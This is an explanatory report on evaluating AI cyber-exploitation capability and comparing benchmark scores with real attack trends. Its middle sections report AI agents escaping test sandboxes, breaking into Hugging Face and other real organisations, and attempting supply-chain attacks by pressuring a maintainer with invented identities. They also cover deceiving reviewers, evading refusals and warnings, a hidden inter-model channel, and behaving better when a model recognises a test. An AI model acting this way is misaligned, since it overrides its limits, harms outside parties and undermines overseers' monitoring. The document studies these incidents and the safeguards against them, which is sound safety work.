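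Counting only flags from attacks lowered every model's score by 17.4 to 22.6 points. This is a harsh standard, because an agent that breaks a cipher by reasoning has done what the puzzle required. Also counting flags from confirmed reasoning would reduce the average loss from about 21 points to about 12. The strict standard also changed the models' ranking, with a correlation of 0.60 between the old and new rankings, where 1 would mean no change.

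The correction varied far more between collections than between models. Only 8.6 per cent of flags were unsupported in a collection called CTFTiny, compared with 31.0 per cent in Cybench. Near-perfect results on Cybench are therefore weaker evidence of hacking skill than they appear.

Milner and colleagues tried using a keyword filter to avoid reading whole runs, but it flagged 28.2 per cent of the genuine solutions and 29.0 per cent of the unsupported ones, so it could not tell them apart. Their own method relies on AI judges. Security researchers who re-examined a sample of 92 runs agreed with 93.5 per cent of the "genuine" verdicts and 86.7 per cent of the verdicts that no exploit had taken place. ExploitGym's flags are protected much more carefully than those in many puzzles, so simply subtracting 16 per cent from its scores would not be a valid correction.

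### Credit for partial progress

All-or-nothing scoring can hide a model's ability. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov et al., April 2026) tested ten models on ten vulnerable virtual machines. No agent captured a final flag in preliminary tests, so counting solved machines would have given every model zero. The researchers instead divided each challenge into checkpoints, such as finding a password or getting a first foothold, and measured the share each model completed.

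GPT-5.1 Codex Max came first with 35 per cent, and the weakest model completed 5 per cent. The researchers excluded expensive models and limited each run to 60 steps, so these figures don't measure the best that AI could do, but they still separate models that would otherwise have tied. Agents made most of their progress in the first 20 steps, then often repeated failed commands or started again. Some got into a machine and looked for the flag without first trying to gain full control.

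A model could score 35 per cent by completing about the first third of every challenge without ever taking over a machine, so the score shouldn't be read as its chance of breaking in. The checkpoints also follow published solutions, so an agent that finds a quicker route might lose marks for the steps it skipped. Al-Kaswan and colleagues avoid most of this problem by choosing challenges with a single known route, but real networks rarely have only one.

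Grading was also difficult. The logs were so long that one AI model summarised them before another awarded the checkpoints. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the best pair of models reached 0.72 with human graders, compared with 0.78 between human graders. When Al-Kaswan and colleagues used Grok 4.1 Fast for the summaries, agreement with human graders fell below 0 for every grading model they tried, perhaps because the summaries left out the evidence.

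### Several tries

Suppose Heron has a 30 per cent chance of exploiting Larch on each independent try. The chance that five tries all fail is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent, so Heron has about an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five tries. Testers call the 30 per cent figure pass@1 and the 83 per cent figure pass@5. A developer that published pass@1 for Wren and pass@5 for Heron could report a large improvement even if the two models were equally good.

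The calculation works for one task, but not for an average over many. Heron could also average 30 per cent by always solving three tasks out of ten and never solving the other seven, and its pass@5 would then still be 30 per cent. Astra's results on CWE-bench, the test of repairing software, are closer to this pattern. It passed 64.2 per cent of its attempts and solved 72.8 per cent of tasks at least once in four attempts. If every task had been equally hard and every attempt independent, it would have solved 98 per cent of tasks at least once.

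The right figure for a risk assessment depends on the consequences of a failed attempt for the attacker. Criminals can practise on a private copy of Larch and fail a hundred times without anyone noticing, so a figure for many tries is appropriate. On a company's live server, a failed exploit may crash the program and alert the staff, so pass@1 is the better guide. Price also matters, because five tries can cost five times as much as one.

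### How much ten runs can show

A success rate from a few runs is uncertain, even if the test was fair. A 95 per cent confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. The intervals below use the exact binomial method, which suits small numbers of runs.

| Result | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 20% | 3–56% |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 7–65% |
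| 6 of 10 | 60% | 26–88% |
| 11 of 11 | 100% | 72–100% |
| 12 of 12 | 100% | 74–100% |

The first version of Mythos Preview finished AISI's 32-step network attack in three of ten runs, and according to one report, GPT-5.5 finished it in two of ten. The confidence intervals overlap almost completely, so ten runs each are too few to tell which model is better. If the true rates were 30 and 20 per cent, testers would need about 290 runs of each model for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Those runs would cost about $49,000 per model at $168 a run, the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's Zero Energy network.

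A larger gap can also arise by chance. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished the same network in six of ten attempts. If both versions had a true success rate of about 45 per cent, their results would still differ by at least three runs about a quarter of the time. The later version also completed Cooling Tower, which the first had failed, so there is other evidence that it improved. Counting the steps completed also helps, because it uses information from unfinished runs.

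GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on Zero Energy, which puts the lower end of the confidence interval for its success rate at about 73.5 per cent. A model with that true rate would succeed in all 12 runs about once in 40 such tests. The result therefore rules out a true rate of 50 per cent quite firmly, but it does not rule out 80 per cent.

Intervals of this kind reflect only random variation between runs on the same target. Predicting how a model would do on other software also requires accounting for the small number of targets. Five attempts at each of 20 flaws give 100 results, but treating them as independent would make the prediction look far more certain than it is, because they cover only 20 flaws.

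### When a test is too easy

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer tell them apart. A slightly better model and one ten times as capable would both score 100 per cent.

AISI met this problem when it estimated the longest task, in human working time, that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time. The longest task AISI used takes a person 12 hours. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved the longest tasks nearly every time, so the upper ends of the estimates for these models are very uncertain. AISI would need longer tasks to find out where the models begin to fail.

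If testers have ruled out contamination and shortcuts, a perfect score is still good evidence that a model can do the tasks in the test, and it may be enough to show that the model has reached a threshold. Testers can make an old test informative again by cutting the budget, switching on more defences or comparing costs, as with the two Astra models on Zero Energy.

Scores can also stop rising well below 100 per cent, either because the remaining flaws can't be exploited or because the grading is bad. OpenAI found that SEC-bench Pro's public grader could not accurately identify which flaw had caused a crash, and that this created an "error ceiling". OpenAI added a second agent to check whether repairing the relevant code stops the model's input from working.

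Evaluators therefore need to explain why a curve is flat before they draw a conclusion from it. On AISI's 32-step network, both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the later version of Mythos Preview stopped improving before they reached 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues think that Sonnet 4.5 had reached the limit of its ability, whereas Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps.

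## Keeping the tests from harming real systems

Most of the conditions that make an exploit test accurate also make it dangerous. Testers switch off the model's safeguards, give it good tools and a large budget, and tell it to break into something. The result is close to a real attacker, and only the test environment keeps it away from other people's computers. In July 2026, agents in tests run by OpenAI and by AISI acted against real organisations and people.

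The test environment is also software and has its own vulnerabilities. A model that can find zero-days in a browser may find one in the sandbox around it, and the testers don't know how capable the model is until they have run the test. Siddik (2026), in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, therefore treats the test environment as part of the security boundary. A benchmark score does not show whether that boundary would hold.

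### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that, during an internal run of ExploitGym, its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, with refusals reduced and the usual filters off.

The agents had no direct internet access in the test environment, but they got out by exploiting a zero-day in third-party software that OpenAI ran there. Once online, they inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to ExploitGym, broke in and took solutions from its production database. They carried out tens of thousands of actions over one weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). They also used publicly exposed login details to enter four accounts on four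 other services.

OpenAI found no sign of any aim beyond solving the benchmark, but Hugging Face still had to deal with the kind of intrusion a criminal might have carried out. Security staff at both companies noticed the activity, but commercial AI models hindered Hugging Face's investigation. Siddik recounts that the models' safety filters blocked the analysis of real attack commands because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face used open-source models instead.

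OpenAI shut down the prototype and tightened the controls on its research systems, which slowed its research somewhat. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that the company also paused some work in which models could run code or reach the internet, and introduced monitoring designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity.

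Testers can remove a filter that blocks exploit writing and still keep an alarm for traffic leaving the test environment. The filter would have spoiled OpenAI's measurement of the models' full ability, but the alarm would not have affected it.

Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its cyber test runs and found three similar incidents, in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation. A configuration mistake had left the test environment, supplied by Irregular, connected to the internet. The models were told in their prompt that they had no internet access, so they reasonably took the real systems for part of the exercise.

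The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached real systems and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 reached the same conclusion, but then reasoned that it was in a simulation after all. Only an internal research prototype stopped, and later than Anthropic would have liked. The three incidents occurred in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000, but a developer testing at this scale should expect rare failures.

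### AISI's agents and the open-source maintainer

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models attempted challenges on two cyber ranges. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. The incident involved no escape, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' cyber filters.

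In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack. It tried to put malicious code into a public open-source project, which would have passed the code on to everyone who used the software. The agent researched the project's maintainers and used several invented people to press one of them to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. Agents also sent messages and files to other people to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. One member of the public was suspicious and opened the code in an isolated environment.

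AISI found no real-world harm from the activity, but says that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. The activity began on 25 July. AISI's general security monitoring raised an alarm on 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour.

| | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
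| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 behaved this way in nine of 43 runs (21 per cent), but that isn't a reliable estimate of how often it would do so, because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, the website where the project keeps its code, and later agents found and used them.

The test's design contributed too. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the challenge appear impossible to solve within the intended scope. The agents also had no instruction to leave real people alone, because earlier models hadn't seemed to need one. But bad instructions can't fully explain the behaviour, since some agents went out of scope even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

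### The pause and the three changes

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most testing could resume, after staff made three changes with help from the National Cyber Security Centre.

- **Internet access.** Testers must now justify giving agents internet access, which had been the default on the cyber ranges. Finer network controls limit what an agent can reach.
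- **Live monitoring.** A system watches each run as it happens and can flag or block actions outside the test's scope.
- **Redesigned evaluations.** Testers assume that a capable model may exceed its task and limit in advance what it could do. They also check that the intended route to a solution works.

Live monitoring is harder in an attack test than in ordinary use, because nearly everything the agent is supposed to do looks malicious. The monitor has to check the target of each action as well as the action itself. Sending exploit code to a machine on the test range is expected, but messaging a stranger on GitHub is an emergency, even if the message is friendly. Blocking too much also lowers the model's score, so testers need to record every intervention.

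Siddik suggests preparations that would suit the Larch assessors. Before they run Heron on their copy of a small company's network, they should write down its goal and limits, list every tool, password and route out of the network, and try those routes themselves. They should also keep full records and decide who can stop the run and who will contact anyone it affects.

### What a test loses when it goes offline

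Real attackers use the internet to download tools, read documentation, look up a company's staff and rent servers. Cutting off a model's internet access makes a test safer but less realistic, because the model may do worse than it would if a criminal were using it.

ExploitGym loses relatively little from being run offline, as it was in OpenAI's updated version, because the test supplies most of what the task requires. Running it offline also stops an agent from finding and copying a published exploit. The score may still be too low, because a real attacker could download a missing tool or look up how an unfamiliar part of the program works. Measuring the difference would require testing the same model both online and offline.

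An offline test leaves out more when it covers a whole attack. The first step in the Larch scenario is to find companies that run the program, and Heron can't do that offline unless the assessors build a miniature internet for it to search. An offline test also leaves out persuading real employees, which is good because those people could be harmed.

An "offline" test environment may still have some connections open. OpenAI's July environment had no direct internet access, but it did have a controlled way to install software packages. Anyone publishing a score should therefore state which connections remained open. After the incident, OpenAI put its models inside virtual machines and cut the whole cluster of computers off from the internet (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). It also has teams of its strongest models look for ways out.

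Those teams escaped from the virtual machines and discovered a hidden way to communicate with each other, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws and added checks. The company also built a stored copy of web pages that agents can browse without touching live sites. This lets a model read documentation again, but doesn't provide the live servers and accounts that an attacker would use.

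### Testing whether a model stays within scope

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model will attack something outside its task when the task is extremely difficult or impossible. The test uses some of the hardest ExploitGym problems, with a second flag hidden in the surrounding test software. Taking that flag requires a substantial attack, about as difficult as some of the easier ExploitGym problems. A well-behaved model should leave the second flag alone, however many times it fails at the assigned problem.

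OpenAI reports in its system card that Sol mounted a substantial attack on the second flag in 55.4 per cent of cases at maximum reasoning effort. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3 per cent of cases. In its launch announcement, OpenAI gives 48 per cent for Sol without stating the reasoning effort, so the system card's figure is the better one to quote.

This test measures propensity, meaning what a model tends to do without being asked. To test capability, evaluators would tell the model to take the second flag and count how often it succeeded. A model too weak to break into the test software and a model that could break in but doesn't try might both score zero, although only the second has shown restraint. Astra's zero probably isn't due to a lack of skill, since it beats Sol on nearly every exploitation test.

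A model's low propensity to attack doesn't reduce the risk of misuse, because a criminal who gets past the safeguards will tell it to attack. It matters for the risk that the model attacks something on its own, including during a test. An assessor should therefore keep the propensity result separate from the capability score.

Propensity also varies with the situation. OpenAI ran several other tests of whether models respect limits.

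| Unwanted behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking the second flag | 55.4% | 0% |
| Trying to get round an automatic reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Looking for a way round a warning or an access error | 64% | 19% |
| Following improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |

Astra did better on all four, but it still looked for a way round warnings in nearly a fifth of cases, mostly where little was at stake. OpenAI cautions that the zero for the second flag comes from two planted services and does not show that Astra would respect every limit. A model with a true misbehaviour rate of about 1 per cent could also get through 300 runs without an incident by chance, and that rate would mean 1,410 incidents in a set of runs as large as Anthropic's.

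In September, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that the simulation had no internet access and the filters were off. After receiving a summary of earlier failed attempts, Astra created fake identities and used them to get malicious code past a reviewer. This doesn't contradict the result of OpenAI's test, but an assessor who saw only that test would have missed it, because a model that leaves a hidden flag alone may still deceive a reviewer.

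A model may also behave well because it recognises a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) explains that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, but disagree about why newer models behave better, which could be because of better training or awareness of being evaluated. In simulations of its internal coding work, OpenAI found signs of such awareness in 9.6 per cent of Astra's runs and 2.8 per cent of Sol's. With those runs excluded, Astra still received about 57 per cent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour. This suggests that awareness that Astra put into words does not account for the improvement, though Astra may also notice a test without mentioning it.

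### When a test finds a real flaw

A successful zero-day test can endanger people even if nothing leaves the test environment, because the testers now have a working attack on unpatched software that other people use. The testers should report the flaw to the maintainers promptly and keep the details secret until a fix is available. They also need to guard the records of the run as carefully as the exploit, because anyone who can read the records may be able to repeat the attack.

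OpenAI reported the zero-day from the July incident to the software's vendor, along with other flaws its models found in the same product. Astra used two zero-days in the refreshed ExploitBench. OpenAI has said that it is informing the maintainers but has given no further details.

Keeping a flaw secret until it is patched delays outside checking. Suppose the model Heron finds a zero-day in Larch in September, Heron's developer releases the model in October, and Larch's makers finish their patch in December. For two months, customers and most outside researchers would have to take the developer's word that the flaw was new and serious. A fingerprint like those Anthropic published would not prove either claim.

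A developer could let a few independent experts examine the exploit in confidence before release to confirm that it works, although every extra copy increases the chance of a leak. Secrecy also complicates the Code's requirement for random samples from each relevant test, since a sample from a zero-day test might contain a working exploit. The developer would need to agree with the AI Office on a safe way to provide such samples.

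## Comparing test results with real attacks and defences

Models could take over an undefended practice network in April 2026 and a hardened one by December. If test scores translated directly into harm, attackers should have done far more damage over the same months. Sceptics doubted that the link was so direct. In June, Epoch AI summarised one of their arguments, that GPT-5.5 matched Claude Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and no catastrophe had followed GPT-5.5's release. The evidence since then is mixed, and most of it concerns flaws, patches and exploits rather than losses.

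### Attacks in which AI played a part

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people made only a few decisions. A few of the intrusions succeeded. Claude sometimes reported login details that did not work, so somebody had to check its results. The group relied mostly on existing security tools, so the campaign is better evidence that a model can replace an attacker's staff than that it can write new exploits.

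There is less public evidence about exploits that AI wrote for real attackers. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports that Google has confirmed the first use of an AI-developed zero-day exploit by real attackers. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* adds that Google disrupted the campaign. This case shows that criminals or spies can get such an exploit, but not how often they do.

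The Jakarta Post reported in December 2026 that separate AI-assisted attacks had recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department. That one-sentence account doesn't identify the attackers or describe what the AI did. An assessor should not cite these attacks as evidence about exploit writing without both details. If criminals broke into Larch's server with a stolen password and then asked Heron to write the ransom note, the attack would be AI-assisted, but it would provide no evidence about Heron's ability to exploit software.

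The July break-in at Hugging Face is clearer evidence of what a model can do to a real company, although no criminal was involved and OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards. Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026) reports an estimate that the break-in took hours and would probably have taken a human weeks.

### From patch to exploit in hours

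The patch gap is the time between when a patch is published and when it is installed. Defenders used to be fairly safe for much of that time because attackers were still writing an exploit. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 analysis in which 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit. WannaCry began spreading 59 days after Microsoft released its patch.

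Researchers at Anthropic measured how quickly models could turn security patches into exploits. They gave six models 18 patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine, along with the engine versions from before and after each patch. The models had no internet access and did not see the original bug reports. To pass, an exploit had to read a secret file that ordinary JavaScript cannot reach, and had to fail on the patched version.

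A second test used 21 patches for the Windows kernel. Microsoft doesn't publish the source code, so the models had to compare compiled programs. They started with a restricted account and had to gain full control of the machine.

| | Firefox (18 patches) | Windows kernel (21 patches) |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws Mythos Preview could trigger | 14 | 18 |
| Time to its first crash | 12 minutes | 31 minutes |
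| Flaws Mythos Preview fully exploited | 8 | 8 |
| Time to its slowest exploit | About 12 hours | About 5.7 hours |
| Flaws Claude Opus 4.8 fully exploited | 2 | 0 |

The 5.7-hour figure comes from Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours*. Each time is for the fastest of three attempts at a flaw, and the Windows times leave out about two hours of automated preparation, but they are all still far shorter than a month. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in model use, or about $2,000 each.

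Xiao and colleagues capped each Firefox attempt at three million tokens, whereas AISI allowed 100 million on its network tests. A better-funded attacker might therefore exploit more of the flaws. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those and fully exploited at least one that Microsoft had rated unlikely to be exploited. A company that uses these ratings to decide which patches can wait may be leaving itself open to attack.

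The study covers only the exploitation stage. The Firefox exploits worked against the JavaScript engine alone, so an attacker would still have to escape the browser's sandbox. The Windows exploits are useful only to someone who already has an account on the machine. Xiao and colleagues also left out finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection. If these steps take the criminals in the Larch scenario a week, and writing the exploit now takes 12 hours instead of 30 days, the whole attack shrinks from 37 days to seven and a half. Writing the exploit 60 times as fast therefore makes the whole attack only about five times as fast.

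### How much time defenders have left

A company is exposed to an N-day exploit from when the exploit exists until the company installs the patch. Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (2026) reports that customers of Synack, a security testing company, took an average of 38 days to fix a flaw in 2025. The table applies that delay to a company running Larch, assuming attackers start work on the day the patch is released.

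| Company installs the patch after | Days exposed if the exploit takes 30 days | Days exposed if the exploit takes 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 63 days | 33 | 62.5 |
| 38 days | 8 | 37.5 |
| 7 days | 0 | 6.5 |
| 12 hours | 0 | 0 |

When attackers develop exploits faster, the same improvement in patching reduces exposure by a smaller proportion. Synack's customers took 63 days to patch in 2024. Cutting that to 38 days would reduce a company's exposure to a slow attacker by about three quarters, from 33 days to 8, but would reduce its exposure to an attacker with Mythos Preview by only 40 per cent.

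Even companies that patch quickly may not install a fix before an exploit is ready. Xiao and colleagues use Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's automatic update service, as an example of relatively fast patching. It typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90 per cent of a company's enrolled devices, and forces a restart only on day 11. Mythos Preview would have finished all eight Windows exploits within the first day.

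Firefox users can be exposed to attack before an update is available, because Mozilla develops the browser in public and anyone can read a fix in the source code before the release that contains it. For the patches in the study, the median time between a fix becoming public and its release was 19 days. Mozilla has since moved its small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule, which helps users more than reminders to update could.

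Patching within hours can disrupt operations. Axios notes that companies often test patches first to avoid crashes, and that many fixes require downtime. Xiao and colleagues expect the worst exposure in systems that owners can update only at fixed times, such as medical devices and industrial equipment. Companies also have more patches to install. Business Standard reports that Oracle's July 2026 update fixed 1,449 flaws, up from 309 a year earlier.

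### Counting the flaws that attackers use

If faster exploit writing had already changed criminals' behaviour, the number of exploited flaws should have risen. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, lists flaws with evidence of real exploitation. By mid-November 2026, it had counted more than 100,000 new CVE records for the year and put the share that had been exploited at around 1.4 per cent, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026).

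Even if attackers exploit a steady share of flaws, the number they exploit rises with the total. At 1.4 per cent, they would exploit 700 of 50,000 flaws but 1,400 of 100,000, so defenders would have twice as many attacks to prepare for.

The real increase is smaller, because the share was higher in 2025.

| | 2025 | 2026, to mid-November |
|---|---|---|
| New CVE records | 48,150 | About 100,000 |
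| Flaws added to VulnCheck's exploited list | 884 | 1,363 |
| Additions as a share of new records | 1.8% | 1.4% |

The 2025 figures come from KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) and VulnCheck (2026). The total roughly doubled and the share fell by about a quarter, so additions to the exploited list were already 54 per cent higher than in 2025 with six weeks of 2026 left. At the same pace, 2026 would end with about 1,570 additions, 78 per cent more than 2025.

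Most of the rise is recent. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counted 495 newly exploited flaws from January to June, only 10 per cent more than in the previous six months, and concluded that the evidence so far did not support the alarm about AI. If VulnCheck counted in the same way afterwards, it added another 868 in the next four and a half months, or about 190 a month, compared with about 80 in the first half. The US government's list shows a similar change. Business Standard found no rise on that list in July, but KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions by 27 November, against 224 in 2025.

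These figures don't show that AI caused the increase. An entry on VulnCheck's list means that somebody exploited the flaw, with or without a model. Each flaw counts once, whether attackers used it against one company or 10,000. A third of the additions in the first half of the year were in content management systems, the software behind many websites. Attackers exploited these systems heavily long before they had language models.

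#### Why the share is a poor measure of danger

VulnCheck calculates the share by dividing the number of flaws added to its exploited list in a given period by the number of CVE records published in that period. Many of the exploited flaws were published before that period, so the share does not measure the chance that attackers will exploit a particular new flaw.

Defenders can also lower the share without stopping any attacks. Suppose attackers are exploiting the only known flaw in Larch. Larch's makers then use Heron to find nine more, and fix and publish them all. The exploited share falls from 100 per cent to 10 per cent, although the attacks haven't changed.

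Something similar has been happening across the industry. A VulnCheck researcher quoted by KIberblick attributes most of the year's increase in reported flaws to people searching with AI. Many of these people work for the companies that make the software. Google's staff, for example, reported 401 of the 433 flaws fixed in one Chrome update in July. Some of the increase comes from changes in record-keeping. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) notes that GitHub and VulnCheck had expanded their cataloguing and added old records.

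Attackers do not appear to exploit flaws found by AI more often than other flaws. Garrity checked 1,061 AI-found flaws against the list of exploited flaws and found 14 on it, or 1.3 per cent, almost the same share as for flaws in general. But many of the 1,061 were new, and attackers often take months to start exploiting a flaw.

#### Are attackers getting faster?

Measurements of how quickly attackers exploit published flaws differ widely. Garrity found that the median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Business Standard quotes an adviser at the security company Recorded Future who puts the average at 24 hours, down from 72. The two sources presumably counted different flaws or measured from different starting points, so an assessor can compare each source's figures over time but not with the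 other's.

The trend towards faster exploitation is also weaker than either comparison suggests. Garrity found that attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, about the same as in 2024 and 2025. If criminals had been turning patches into exploits on a large scale, this number should have gone up. However, Anthropic was still restricting Mythos Preview to selected partners, so criminals may have lacked a good enough model.

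Some attackers do try to exploit flaws within hours of publication. Clubic reports that VulnCheck published flaws in a refrigeration controller used by supermarkets. A VulnCheck honeypot, a machine set up to attract and record attacks, detected the first attempt 1 hour and 40 minutes after the flaws appeared in the US government's database. One of the flaws gives an attacker full control with a single request, so the speed may have more to do with how easy the target was than with AI.

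### Was Mythos Preview overrated?

Epoch AI's June review treats exploitation separately from discovery. For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90 per cent confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

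Part of the dispute came from confusing two versions of Mythos Preview. Some published comparisons used an early version, which was about as good as GPT-5.5 at cyber tasks, and the sceptics were right about that version. The version that Anthropic gave its partners in April, which it had described as dangerous, was much stronger.

Epoch AI had no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws, so it counted published flaws at 21 organisations. The number of serious flaws was 142 per cent above the 2025 average in April and 262 per cent above it, or 3.6 times the average, in May. But some of this rise may reflect greater spending, because Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software, had offered partners up to $100 million of model use for the search. If the organisations had spent ten times as much on the search as before, they would have found fewer flaws per dollar,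 even with a better model.

Mythos Preview's test on the code library curl is a rare one on software that other AI tools had already searched thoroughly. It found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that its advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better, which would still save reviewers a lot of time.

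Later evidence makes even that advantage look less certain. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5 per cent of findings as high or critical, while the software's maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities* reports that, in earlier reviews published in May, 90.6 per cent of 1,752 findings rated high or critical were real flaws, but reviewers confirmed only 62.4 per cent as that severe.

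### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April, arguing, as it still does, that the abilities that make a model dangerous also help defenders find and repair flaws. The results are stronger evidence of help with finding flaws than with repairing them. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single Firefox release with Mythos Preview's help, but open-source projects, many of which have few or no staff, have struggled to keep up with repairs.

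Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the open-source flaws it has reported or plans to report. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) breaks down the ledger's 7,349 entries as of 2 November.

| Status | Entries |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |
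| Not yet reported | 193 |

By this count, maintainers had fixed about 4 per cent of the valid flaws reported to them. Garrity points out in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that the number marked fixed rose by only 15 in two months, while Anthropic found nearly 12,000 more possible flaws.

The ledger's "fixed" label leaves out many repairs. Anthropic's (2026) dashboard for the same day lists 629 patched flaws out of 5,087 reported, or 12 per cent. Its count is higher because it includes fixes from maintainers who never replied to the report. VulnCheck noted in September that the dashboard figure was 421, so maintainers fixed about 200 flaws in those two months, not 15. Neither count includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco found and fixed in their own products.

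The backlog is growing on either count. By 22 May, maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, or 6 per cent, according to Anthropic figures preserved in Openwall (2026). By November, the share patched had doubled, but the number of unpatched reported flaws had tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Some of those reports were only weeks old. Serious flaws took about two weeks to patch on average in the programme's first months, according to The Indian Express, and some maintainers were already asking Anthropic to slow down.

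Checking is also slow. Anthropic's models had found 37,966 possible flaws by November, and outside security companies had reviewed 6,376 of them. They confirmed 94 per cent, but that rate can't be applied to the other 83 per cent of the findings, which nobody outside Anthropic has reviewed in this way. The confirmed flaws also include duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. Curl's lead maintainer found that 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic described no vulnerability and six described low-severity ones. He was still assessing the other nine.

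For anyone who doesn't install it, a fix from Project Glasswing also turns a flaw that perhaps nobody else knew about into an N-day.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Lohn suggests asking how AI changes the balance between attack and defence, since people have argued for decades about which side had the advantage to begin with. Several of the arguments he collected apply to exploit writing. Defenders have traditionally benefited from the time attacks take, but Mythos Preview has removed much of that time for N-days. Defenders are also at a disadvantage because defence has to be reliable. A company that installs a bad patch may shut down its own business, while an attacker loses little if an exploit crashes a stranger's server.

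Defenders still have advantages that models can strengthen. They can search their own source code for flaws before release, when attackers can't yet examine the software, and they can monitor their own networks. Model developers have also given defenders early access to the strongest models. An official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told Expert Insights that government teams were finding flaws that would once have taken weeks or months to find.

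The value of that early access depends on whether attackers would have found the same flaws. If so, each repair prevents a future attack. But if software contains so many flaws that two searches seldom find the same one, repairing a few hundred leaves attackers with plenty of others. The 1,654 duplicates in Anthropic's ledger suggest a good deal of overlap, assuming many of them are flaws that other people had already reported. Overlap also makes the 4,866 reported but unfixed flaws more worrying, because an attacker with a similar model could find them too.

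The balance probably differs between organisations. A browser maker that can search its code with the best models and send a fix to most users within days may well be safer than it was in 2025. A hospital that can restart its equipment only once a quarter gets little benefit from the same fixes until it installs them, and in the meantime anyone with a few thousand dollars can try to turn them into exploits. Xiao and colleagues recommend rewriting important software in programming languages that prevent memory errors, which would help both organisations because it removes whole groups of flaws before anyone has to patch them.

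### How the National Cyber Security Centre reads Zero Energy

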